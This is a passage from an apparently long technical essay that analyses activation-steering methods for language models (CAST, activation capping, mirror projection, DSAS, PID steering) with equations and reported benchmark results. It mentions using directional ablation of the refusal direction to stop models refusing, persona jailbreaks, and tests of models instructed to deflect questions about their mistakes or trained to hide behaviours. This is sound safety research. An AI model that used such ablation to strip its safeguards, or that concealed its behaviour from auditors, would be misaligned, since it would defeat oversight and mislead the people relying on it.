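A perfect refusal vector would raise these figures to 86 and 50. The remaining 14 harmful prompts would still get an answer at any steering strength, because they never trigger steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports this problem in Gemma 2 2B, where CAST reduced toxicity only a little because it often didn't steer.

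With h for the detector's hit rate, S for the refusal rate with steering and U for the rate without it, the overall refusal rate on harmful prompts is

R = hS + (1 − h)U

Solving for h gives a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts that the detector caught in the original tests. For Hermes 2 Pro, h = (83.3 − 19.3) / (98.0 − 19.3) = 0.81. For five of the other models, h is between 0.76 and 0.83. The formula fails for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused slightly more harmful prompts with CAST than with the constant push. The estimate assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch prompts that the model would refuse anyway and prompts that it would answer. If so, CAST missed about a fifth of the harmful prompts, but the models refused some of those without steering.

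F1 also depends on the mix of prompts. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, the invented detector would have an F1 of 0.86. With 10 harmful prompts among 1,000 harmless ones, its F1 would fall to 0.24, because it would raise 50 false alarms for 8 hits. CAST's search uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a service that rarely receives harmful ones may need a stricter threshold than the search selects. Lee and colleagues note that users can adjust the threshold, but they didn't explore this further.

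### K-CAST: choosing which way to push

A detector can also determine whether the steering vector is added or subtracted. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this to logic problems. Language models tend to classify an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable. For example, "All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; therefore all edible fruits are fruits" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

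The steering vector was the average activation on arguments the model judged correctly minus the average on those it judged wrongly. Steering at a fixed strength improved six of eight models on a measure that combines accuracy and bias. For the other two, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the best fixed strength was zero. Negative strengths made the models more accurate on valid arguments and positive strengths made them more accurate on invalid ones, so any fixed sign improved accuracy on one type of argument at the expense of the other.

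They first adapted CAST by building one condition vector for valid arguments and another for invalid ones, then choosing the sign according to which vector the current activation resembled more. Averaging many arguments into one vector can lose information, for instance if valid arguments form several separate clusters. Their own method, K-CAST, therefore stores the activation of every training argument. For a new argument, it finds the k stored activations with the highest cosine similarity and takes a majority vote on whether the argument is valid. With y = 1 for a vote of "valid" and y = −1 for "invalid", the steered activation is

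x' = x − yαv

In the results below, the content effect is the average gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments and between valid and invalid ones, so lower is better.

| | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy | Llama content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B accuracy | Qwen content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 77.8 | 17.5 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0 | 15.7 | 85.9 | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6 | 4.0 | 85.3 | 5.2 |

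The gain of nearly 15 points in Llama is large, but K-CAST didn't improve Qwen's accuracy. The arguments were synthetic. Valentino and colleagues tested transfer to other reasoning tasks using fixed steering on other models.

It is also unclear how much K-CAST improves the model's reasoning. Its detector decides whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer. A useful comparison would be to take the neighbours' vote as the answer in place of the model's output. If the vote alone were right 93% of the time, that would show that Llama's activations already contained the answer and that steering only transferred it to the output.

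Errors can have worse effects in K-CAST than in CAST. CAST leaves the activation unchanged when it misses a harmful prompt, but a wrong vote in K-CAST pushes the activation in the wrong direction. If v has length 1, the activation's projection onto v ends up 2α away from where a correct vote would have put it.

### Why a category trigger isn't feedback

CAST and K-CAST use feedforward conditions. Removing CAST's steering at the tenth token of an answer may change the text, but the steering at the eleventh token stays the same, because whether CAST steers is determined before the answer begins.

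CAST doesn't check whether the steering worked. In the online demonstration, it correctly detected a request to design a virtual legal assistant. The steered model replied, "I am not an AI, but I can provide you with information", then said that it couldn't give legal advice. CAST kept the steering strength the same throughout, whereas a controller that measured refusal could have increased it after the weak opening.

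Deciding only once whether to steer takes little compute and prevents the steering from switching on and off in the middle of an answer. The unmodified model answers any harmless prompt that passes the check. Deciding once may also suit refusal well, since a model often refuses in its first sentence.

CAST is less suited to conversations that change topic. Suppose a user asks the model with the legal condition for a story about a dog. The score is above the threshold, so CAST doesn't steer. Halfway through the story, the dog's owner visits a lawyer, who explains at length how to get out of a lease. CAST still doesn't steer, because it never checks the answer. If the user had instead asked a legal question and then requested a story about a dog in the same message, CAST could have steered towards refusal throughout the story.

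Whether the service steers the next reply depends on how much of the conversation it checks. A new message such as "And what about the second one?" gives little sign of the topic on its own, but if the service checks the whole conversation, earlier text can outweigh a new topic. Suppose the check averages scores over tokens and compares the result with a threshold of 0.038, and that text about dogs scores 0.040 and legal text scores 0.030. After 2,000 tokens about dogs, it would take more than 500 tokens of legal text to bring the average below the threshold.

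Checking the whole conversation at every turn creates a feedback loop, because the text includes earlier answers that steering may have changed. But the loop measures the topic, not whether the model refused, and it has no setpoint. It could also reinforce itself. A refusal that repeatedly mentions lawyers and legal advice would make the conversation look more legal, which would make CAST more likely to steer the next answer too.

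## Setting the steering strength from the current activation

CAST applies the same push to every token it steers, but the inputs in the three-input example needed pushes of 5, 2 and 0. Calculating the right push while the model runs takes little compute, because the projection v·x is only one dot product per token. Several methods set the steering strength from this projection or a similar measurement.

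### The smallest push that reaches a target

Suppose the goal is to bring the projection of an activation x onto a unit vector v to a target value β*. The change δ must then satisfy

v·(x + δ) = β*

Split δ into a part along v and a part w at right angles to it, so that δ = cv + w. Since v·v = 1 and v·w = 0, the condition becomes c = β* − v·x. It places no limit on w, but the squared length of δ is c² + |w|², so the shortest δ has w = 0. The smallest push therefore gives

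x' = x + (β* − v·x)v

If the target is 3, an activation at −2 moves by 5 and one already at 3 does not move. The term in brackets is the error, and β* is the setpoint. "Smallest" refers to distance in activation space, not to the effect on the text.

Setting β* = 0 gives *directional ablation*, which removes everything an activation has along v:

x' = x − (v·x)v

Researchers have used ablation to stop models refusing, by removing the refusal direction. Its push changes with the activation, although it is often called static because it has no strength to tune and its rule never changes. A token whose activation is at 9 along the direction gets a push of −9, while one at −2 gets a push of +2, which adds some of the behaviour. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) accordingly write ablation as additive steering with a coefficient that may depend on the activation.

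Ablation is probably called "static" because of how people implement it. Ablation multiplies every activation by the same matrix, I − vvᵀ. An engineer can multiply that matrix in advance into the weights that write to the residual stream, so the edited model runs without any steering code. But the size of each change still depends on the activation.

Zero may also be a poor target. If activations along the refusal direction average 2 for harmless prompts and 6 for harmful ones, ablation moves both groups to 0, a value that is normal for neither. A target of 2 would leave the activation for a typical harmless prompt unchanged.

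### Floors and ceilings

Pushing to a target works in both directions, so an input at 4 falls to 3. If a surplus of the behaviour does no harm, it makes more sense to set a floor, which only raises projections:

x' = x + max(β* − v·x, 0)v

A ceiling only lowers them:

x' = x + min(β* − v·x, 0)v

Here is where each rule leaves the three inputs, with β* = 3:

| Rule | From −2 | From 1 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
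| Constant push of 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push to the target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ceiling | −2 | 1 | 3 |

A target erases every difference between tokens along v, so later layers can no longer use them, while a floor erases only the differences below it. Reversing v turns a floor into a ceiling, so whether a method uses a floor or a ceiling can depend only on the sign chosen for v.

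The best-known floor is called *activation capping*. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it to keep chat models in their usual character. The axis is the average activation when a model answers as its default assistant minus the average when it plays other roles. Capping raises any projection onto this axis that is below a threshold τ up to τ and leaves the rest unchanged.

The researchers had reason to prefer a floor on the projection to a constant push. In simulated conversations, projections stayed in the assistant's usual range when the topic was coding or writing, but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Lower projections in the first turn also correlated with more harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52). The projection is a crude indicator of harm, though, because the "angel" and "demon" personas lie about equally far from the assistant, and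 the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large set of recorded answers, and capped eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B. Their main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the models studied. A 60% cut from the lowest of these rates would still leave about 26% of the jailbreaks working. The researchers also chose the threshold and layers by comparing settings on these tests, so the result is probably a little optimistic.

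Capping also affects ordinary answers. The floor, set at the 25th percentile, is close to the assistant's average, so if ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, roughly half fall below the floor and get a small push.

A threshold can also be wrong for a whole group of users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) reports the default assistant's projection in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Only the English projection was above the threshold, which was calibrated in English. In the other 30 languages, capping would push the model even when it was behaving normally, and it would push hardest in the languages with the least text on the web.

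The direction of the axis also varied by language, with cosine similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. But in a steering test on translated jailbreaks in nine languages, using a language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful help by only about two percentage points. Yoo and colleagues measured where the default states lie relative to the threshold but did not evaluate the capped answers in each language, so the harm to ordinary users is still a prediction.

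### Target and mirror projection

A method can also use one value to determine whether to change the activation and another to set its target. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared two such rules with a fixed coefficient in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They trained a logistic regression classifier on activations from good and bad answers to tell the two apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, gave the steering direction v, and its decision boundary gave a threshold m.

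*Steer-to-Target-Projection* leaves a token alone if its projection is at or above m. If it is below, the method moves it to

s = μ + ασ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of good answers. *Steer-to-Mirror-Projection* uses the same threshold but sets the push in proportion to the shortfall:

x' = x + 2α(m − v·x)v, if v·x < m

With α = 0.5, this is exactly a floor at m. With α = 1, it reflects the activation across the boundary. If m = 3, an input at 1 goes to 5 and an input at −2 goes to 8, so the input that started with less of the behaviour ends up with more.

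Neither method makes the smallest possible push in practice. For honesty, the chosen mirror setting was α = 4, which leaves a token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below. The chosen target lay 36 standard deviations above the mean of the good answers. (Herbster and colleagues computed σ from projections averaged over whole answers, and averages vary less than single tokens, so the target is less extreme for a token than it sounds.)

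The main tests used malicious system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In the honesty test, the prompt described a mistake the model had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told the model to deflect questions about the mistake. In the compassion test, the prompt told the model to be dismissive towards distressed users. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

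| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Malicious prompt, unsteered | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Target projection | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

On these scores, setting the strength from the activation has no consistent advantage. The fixed coefficient scores highest in two columns and beats mirror projection by 26 points on honesty for Qwen.

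Most of the honesty gain also depended on steering the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer's tokens, honesty on Llama reached only 38 to 42 across the three methods. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the answer begins. If so, correcting the model as it writes contributes less than the full scores imply.

The selective methods generally preserve the model's other abilities better than the fixed coefficient does. Unsteered Llama scored 82.2 on MMLU. With mirror projection it scored 78.9 when steered for honesty and 82.1 when steered for compassion, while the fixed coefficient lowered the score by about 13 and 7 points. Target projection scored 78.3 for compassion but only 65.8 for honesty, which is worse than the fixed coefficient. Llama's activations on neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method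 steered questions unrelated to honesty. Mirror projection gives a token just below the boundary a small push, but target projection moves it to s, which would explain why the same misplaced boundary lowered the score so much more under target projection. On Qwen, both selective methods stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered score.

Results on the other two benchmarks were similar. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversation tasks that a judge model scores out of 10, and AlpacaEval compares steered answers with unsteered ones. On Llama, mirror projection stayed close to the unsteered model on both. Target projection stayed close for compassion but not for honesty, and the fixed coefficient fell below the baseline on both at the strengths chosen for the main test.

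A weaker fixed coefficient would also have preserved more ability, so part of mirror projection's advantage on Llama could come from steering less. Qwen's compassion results are harder to explain that way, because mirror projection recovered more compassion than the fixed coefficient (78 against 71) and lost less on MMLU.

In a later test on toxicity, a trait the methods weren't developed on, Llama's non-toxicity score rose from 19.6 to 85.0 with the fixed coefficient, 83.1 with target projection and 79.0 with mirror projection. In AlpacaEval, where 50% means no loss, the win rate for the two selective methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tried. With the fixed coefficient, it was 37% at the lowest strength and 6% at the strength used for the toxicity score. However, Herbster and colleagues steered layer 26 for the toxicity scores and layer 29 for AlpacaEval, so the two sets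 of results come from different configurations.

Selective steering also worked better in long conversations. Over ten turns of emotional support on Llama, the share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed coefficient but stayed stable with mirror projection. The extra computation added no measurable delay, and all versions took about 61 milliseconds per token.

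### Honesty tests outside the training scenarios

Herbster and colleagues then tested the same honesty vector on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Its situations differ from those used to build the vector. Llama answered honestly 53.6% of the time without steering, 81.2% with target projection, 77.1% with the fixed coefficient and 75.5% with mirror projection. All three methods raised Qwen's rate from 63% to between 76% and 79%. The honesty vector transfers well, but these results give little reason to prefer an adaptive strength.

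In *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the rest of the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. Herbster and colleagues didn't test fixed-coefficient steering in the game, so that a loss of playing ability wouldn't distort the result. But target projection with this vector had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the crew's wins could have come from impostors playing badly. The 80% win rate with mirror projection is better evidence that the impostors became more honest.

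AuditBench contains models trained to hide a behaviour, which an investigating agent tries to find. The agent succeeded 83% to 91% of the time with the two selective methods, compared with 35% to 39% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool and 42% to 44% with no steering. The selective methods differed from the original tool in both the steering vector and how they set its strength, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

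The last test used a Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. That training had lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with target projection and 74.6% with mirror projection. Steering helped less with the broader misalignment, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%, compared with none before the training.

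### A learned gate

The projection onto the steering vector need not be the best sign that a token needs steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS), from researchers at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, trains a separate detector at every steered layer:

h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

The gate value h lies between 0 and 1. Training fits θ and b to separate *source* examples, such as toxic sentences, from *control* examples that the method should leave alone. In the toxicity tests, training used only 32 of each. The examples had no labels showing which words made a sentence toxic, so the researchers trained the gate on the average activation of each sentence, then applied it to single tokens.

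If T(x) is the activation after some other steering method has acted, DSAS mixes it with the original:

x' = (1 − h(x))x + h(x)T(x)

For additive steering, T(x) = x + λv, and the formula reduces to x' = x + λh(x)v, where h(x) is the gate value. With λ = 5, a token with a gate value of 0.95 gets a push of 4.75, and a token with a value of 0.02 gets 0.1. The gate measures how much a token resembles toxic text, not how far it is from a target, so two clearly toxic tokens get almost the same push even if one needs twice as much. If the gate can't separate toxic from non-toxic text, its values stay near 0.5 and DSAS becomes fixed steering at about half strength.

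The researchers combined DSAS with contrastive activation addition (CAA), Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which pushes activations away from a classifier's boundary, and LinEAS, which learns to map toxic activations to non-toxic ones. They steered the output of the attention step instead of the residual stream. For each row of the table below, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered the MMLU score by at most 3%, both relative to the unsteered model.

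| Method | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU, Qwen 1.5B | MMLU, Gemma 2B | MMLU, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 | 60.8 | 53.1 | 74.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 74.3 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 72.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 72.7 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 | 60.0 | 51.8 | 73.1 |
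| CAA + DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 59.8 | 51.8 | 73.0 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 59.8 | 52.2 | 72.7 |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 72.7 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 59.2 | 52.0 | 73.6 |
| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 | 59.5 | 51.6 | 73.8 |

Adding the gate to each method reduced toxicity in all nine cases, with almost no change in MMLU. For CAA, the further reduction was between 23% and 37%. The gate doesn't change the steering direction, so the gain comes from how the method distributes its strength.

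Whether DSAS beats the other adaptive methods depends on what it is combined with. On Qwen 7B, only CAA with DSAS had lower toxicity than CAST, but CAST had a slightly higher MMLU score. Plain CAA with a well-chosen strength also beat MERA on two of the three models, so adaptive steering doesn't always outperform fixed steering.

A good gate stays nearly closed on harmless text such as Wikipedia sentences and exam questions. The limits on perplexity and MMLU are therefore weak evidence about the quality of answers to toxic prompts, where the gate opens and λ can be large. The researchers give examples from a substitute task, in which they steer a model away from bananas. For a story that began "Once upon a time", plain CAA produced a remark about programming, while the gated version continued with an old man and his many children. For a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated version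 avoided bananas but continued with a muddled passage about text files.

### Other ways to compute the strength

MERA, as the DSAS researchers describe it, sets the push in proportion to the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary, with a margin chosen by cross-validation. It is close to the minimal-push formula with the target at the boundary. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that turns each activation into its own push, with training constrained so that harmless activations produce a push of nearly zero. The matrix can adapt in more ways than a single gate, but it has many more numbers to learn and can overfit when examples are scarce. Zhu and Zhu describe ACT, another adaptive method, as additive steering with a coefficient that can depend on the activation. (They also report that fixed steering over a few tokens can compete with adaptive strengths.)

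*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures how strongly an instruction in the prompt changes the activation at each token, then trains models to approximate those changes when the instruction is absent.

Strength can also depend on the activation without correcting any error. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, select at most 100 individual entries of the model's activations and rescale each one:

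xᵢ' = xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

The multiplier γᵢ is larger for entries that separate good examples from bad ones more reliably. Feng and colleagues argue that rescaling suits varied inputs better than a constant shift because it preserves each entry's sign and relative size. But with γᵢ = 0.5, an entry at 4 increases by 2 and an entry at 1 by only 0.5, so rescaling adds the most to inputs where the entry is already large, which is the opposite of what a floor would do.

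The formula can also move an entry in the wrong direction. Suppose an entry averages −1 on good examples and −3 on bad ones. Because the good average is higher, γᵢ is positive, and an entry of −2 in a new input moves to −3, the average for bad examples.

Choosing individual entries may matter more here than adapting the strength. On yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 70.5% without steering and 73.7% with an earlier method that steers whole blocks of activations. Steering a single entry of one attention head raised accuracy to 74.5%, but that entry was the best of the 32 tried in that head, so chance probably accounts for part of the lead.

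### When reading the activation closes a loop

All these rules use the activation as measured before steering. When steering is applied at a single layer, it can affect later measurements there only through the text the model writes.

Steering several layers adds a faster route for feedback. In DSAS, if an early layer pushes an activation away from the toxic region, the gate at a later layer receives a lower value and applies a weaker push. Changing one push by hand would therefore change the next, so the steering forms a closed loop. Capping works the same way across its eight or sixteen layers, because each layer raises the projection only by the remaining shortfall.

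DSAS fits its gates to unsteered activations, which could have made them inaccurate once steering began. It also tests a version trained so that the gates received steered activations throughout. On Gemma, this version in its best form reduced toxicity to 0.9%, compared with 2.3% for the original, but on the smaller Qwen model it did worse than the original. This suggests that the mismatch does little harm, although it doesn't measure the benefit of feedback. A test of that benefit could take the gate values from a separate, unsteered run of the same text and measure how much worse the results become.

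The *Assistant Axis* experiments also give some idea of how much a memory of past errors would add in conversation. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the model's reply, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If that holds generally, a record of earlier turns would add little to a rule that reads the current activation. Earlier turns would still have some influence, because the user's messages depend on the conversation so far.

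### Limiting the change in the output

A projection shows what is inside the model, but the cost of steering appears in its predictions. One can therefore set the strength by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the unsteered distribution and P_α the distribution at strength α, then

KL(P ‖ P_α) = Σ P(z) ln(P(z) / P_α(z))

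where the sum runs over all tokens z. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

This approach goes back to Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim introduced in 2024 to steer several properties at once. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version that tries a fixed list of strengths and keeps the largest one whose divergence is within a limit ε.

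The earlier example, in which a model completes "I feel" with "ecstatic", "happy" or "tired", shows the effect. These are the divergences at four strengths:

| Strength | After the gloomy paragraph | After the cheerful paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

With ε = 0.2, the rule gives a strength of 1 after the gloomy paragraph and 0.5 after the cheerful one. This is sensible because it took less steering to make "happy" most likely after the cheerful paragraph.

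However, the rule always uses the largest strength allowed, even if the model already behaves as intended, because it measures only how much steering changes the output probabilities. The intended change also counts toward the limit. Suppose a model gives a wrong "no" a probability of 99% and the correct "yes" 1%. Even making the two equally likely would produce a divergence of 0.64, which exceeds a limit of 0.2. A KL limit can therefore restrict steering when the behaviour is most lacking, which is when a floor applies the most steering.

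Zhao and colleagues use the rule in agents that carry out tasks in simulated households, shops and laboratories. For each new task, their system finds similar past tasks and builds a steering vector from the differences between successful and failed attempts. Testing the candidate strengths took 130 milliseconds, compared with 71 for processing the prompt. They list this testing as a separate phase before generation, and they describe the steering as constant during generation. If they choose the strength only in that phase, the method is feedforward, because the tests help set the strength but nothing adjusts it after the model starts writing.

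With Qwen3-8B, the system completed 56.7% of the household tasks, compared with 39.6% without steering and 47.0% with a fixed vector built from the whole dataset. Zhao and colleagues changed both the vector and the method for setting its strength, so these results don't show how much the KL limit contributed.

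## PID steering across the layers of a model

Activation capping and learned gates react to the current activation but keep no record of past errors. PID Steering keeps one, but only while it builds its steering vectors. Nguyen and colleagues released the method in October 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. Its formula comes from the PID controller, which engineers have used since the 1920s. A factory controller might measure a temperature every second and adjust a heater. PID Steering treats each layer of the model as a time step, measures an average error there, and computes a steering vector for that layer.

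### The formula

The error at layer k is a difference in means:

r(k) = mean activation on target examples − mean activation on source examples

To reduce toxicity, the source examples are toxic and the target examples are not. The steering vector for layer k is then

u(k) = Kp r(k) + Ki Σ r(j) + Kd (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the sum covers all the layers before k. The three gains Kp, Ki and Kd are numbers that the user chooses.

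The proportional term, Kp r(k), pushes harder when the current error is larger. The integral term, Ki Σ r(j), keeps growing while the errors point the same way, so a small error that persists over many layers produces a large push. The derivative term depends on how the error has changed since the previous layer. If the error is shrinking, this term points opposite to the error and weakens the push.

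Adding errors from different layers makes sense only if a direction means roughly the same thing in each layer. The shared residual stream helps, and Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the error vectors at any two layers of an unsteered model have positive cosine similarity. But Skifstad and colleagues point out that the typical size of activations varies between layers, so layers with large activations can dominate the sum.

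The *sequential* version of the method steers the source activations at each layer before measuring the error at the next. The *non-sequential* version measures every error on an unsteered model.

### A worked example with single numbers

For small changes, Nguyen and colleagues show that the average error in a steered model follows the rule

e(k+1) = A(e(k) − u(k)) + w

Here e(k) − u(k) is the error left after the push, A describes what the layer does to it, and w is a disturbance that the layer adds. In a real model, e, u and w are vectors, A is a matrix, and both A and w differ between layers. To see how the controller works, treat them all as single numbers and keep A and w constant:

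e(k+1) = 0.8(e(k) − u(k)) + 0.3

Suppose that the error starts at 1.5. Without steering, it stays there, because 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5. This is what happens with sequential steering:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kp = 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kp = 0.5, Ki = 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.35 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

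With only the proportional term, the error settles at 0.5. The push is then 0.25, which leaves an error of 0.25, and the next layer turns this back into 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.5. A larger gain reduces the settled error, to 0.3 with Kp = 1 and about 0.17 with Kp = 2, but never to zero. With Kp = 2 the error also oscillates before it settles, and with Kp above 2.25 the oscillations grow. The disturbance corresponds to the slope in the cruise-control example.

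The integral term removes this leftover error. Once the controller has settled, the sum of past errors is 1.5, which gives a push of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 even though the current error is zero. This push cancels the disturbance, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. But the sum reaches 2.76 by layer 3, and only negative errors can reduce it, so the controller has to overshoot before it can settle.

The disturbance comes from differences between the training prompts. Suppose that there are two prompts, one with an error of 0 and a layer factor of 0.6, and one with an error of 3 and a factor of 1. Their average error is 1.5 and their average factor is 0.8, so one might expect an average of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 at the next layer. But the errors there are actually 0 and 3, which average 1.5. The missing 0.3 is the disturbance. It is positive here because the prompt with the larger error also has the larger factor.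 If every prompt had the same error, or every prompt had the same factor, this disturbance would disappear. (In a real model, the curvature of the layers contributes to w as well, especially when the push leaves activations far from their targets.)

The controller corrects only the average error. If it reduced that error to zero while these two prompts stayed 3 apart, one would be 1.5 short of the target and the other 1.5 past it. Integral action does not reduce the spread between inputs, which is the main problem with fixed steering.

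### Are older steering methods proportional controllers?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that activation addition, directional ablation and Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT), an earlier method that adds a difference in means at each layer, are all proportional controllers. They reason that each method uses a multiple of r(k) and has no integral or derivative term. If they are right, all three methods have the leftover error described in the first row of the table.

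Sequential Mean-AcT is a proportional controller during calibration. It measures r(k) after steering the earlier layers, so the error shrinks when that steering succeeds.

Feedback control doesn't work when r(k) comes from an unsteered model, as in ordinary activation addition. In the worked example, the unsteered error is 1.5 at every layer, so Kp = 0.5 gives a push of 0.75 at every layer. The actual error falls from 1.5 to 0.90, 0.42 and 0.04, and continues toward −1.5. A proportional controller with the same gain settles at +0.5. The error overshoots because the later pushes aren't adjusted for the corrections made by earlier ones.

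Tuning Kp can even remove the leftover error. With Kp = 0.25, the non-sequential push is 0.375 at every layer and the error falls smoothly to zero. The final error of a non-sequential method depends on how well its strength is chosen, so the result about unavoidable steady-state error doesn't apply. If activation addition steers only one layer, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, there is only one push, so the error has no steady state to reach across layers.

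Directional ablation is a less clear case. It subtracts (v·x)v, so it is a proportional rule computed from the live activation. But the error it corrects is the projection of one token, whereas r(k) is the gap between two sets of training examples and supplies only the direction. The gain also differs, because v appears twice in the formula, so halving a unit vector removes a quarter of the projection instead of half.

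### What the derivative term adds

In theory, the derivative term reduces the push as the error falls towards zero, which should make the controller overshoot less. Nguyen and colleagues give a theorem stating that the first overshoot is no larger with the derivative term than without it.

In the worked example, the benefit is small and depends on the gain:

| Kd | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.351 |
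| 0.1 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 0.377 |

The derivative term weakens the push, which keeps the error positive for longer and makes the sum of past errors grow larger. With Kd = 0.25, the sum peaks at 2.98, compared with 2.76 without the derivative term, and the controller later has to bring it back down. The proof of the theorem does not account for this because it compares the two controllers at a single layer and assumes both reached it with the same error and the same sum.

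The argument also requires Kd to stay below a limit. The gains of 0.25 and 0.5 exceed that limit, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem for small gains. A gain above the limit can still reduce overshoot. If the disturbance is zero and everything else stays the same, Kd = 0.25 reduces the largest overshoot from 0.59 to 0.54.

### What the stability conditions assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove a property called input-to-state stability. It means that the effect of the starting error dies away and that a bounded disturbance can produce only a bounded error. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer can stretch a small change. For the proportional controller, the condition is

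M |1 − Kp| < 1

With the integral term added, a sufficient condition (for a positive Ki) is

M |1 − Kp| + M Ki < 1

In the worked example, the left-hand side is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the condition holds.

This is restrictive for real models. For Gemma 2 2B with Kp = 1, Nguyen and colleagues give an interval for Ki of −0.1355 to 0.1355. This implies that M is about 7.4, so the proportional controller has a guarantee only if Kp lies between about 0.86 and 1.14. Steering often still works in their experiments with Kp well outside this range, down to zero. The conditions are therefore much stricter than necessary, as expected from a worst-case bound.

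The result for the integral term also has a problem, because the published condition ignores the sign of Ki. The interval therefore includes negative values, which make the controller push the wrong way for as long as an error persists. In the worked example, Kp = 1 and Ki = −0.1 satisfy the condition, but the error grows without limit.

The cause is a sign error in the appendix. The proof expands (λ − q)(λ − 1) − Mh, where q bounds the effect of the proportional part and h is the size of Ki. The constant term should be q − Mh, but the appendix has q + Mh. With the correct sign, one of the two solutions for λ is always greater than 1, so the proof no longer shows that the error stays bounded.

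This probably matters less in practice than for the theorem. For single numbers, the condition guarantees stability if Ki is positive and the layer has a constant, positive factor. Nguyen and colleagues report that the factor along the initial error direction was never negative in their setup, which is plausible because each layer only adds to the residual stream. But for vectors and changing layers, the conditions are better treated as guidance for choosing gains than as a guarantee.

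Even if correct, the theorem would not guarantee zero error. The integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that a steering push can offset after passing through the layer. The proof also includes a term for how much the required sum changes between layers, because a sum accumulated for one layer may be wrong for the next.

### What "steady state" means in a few dozen layers

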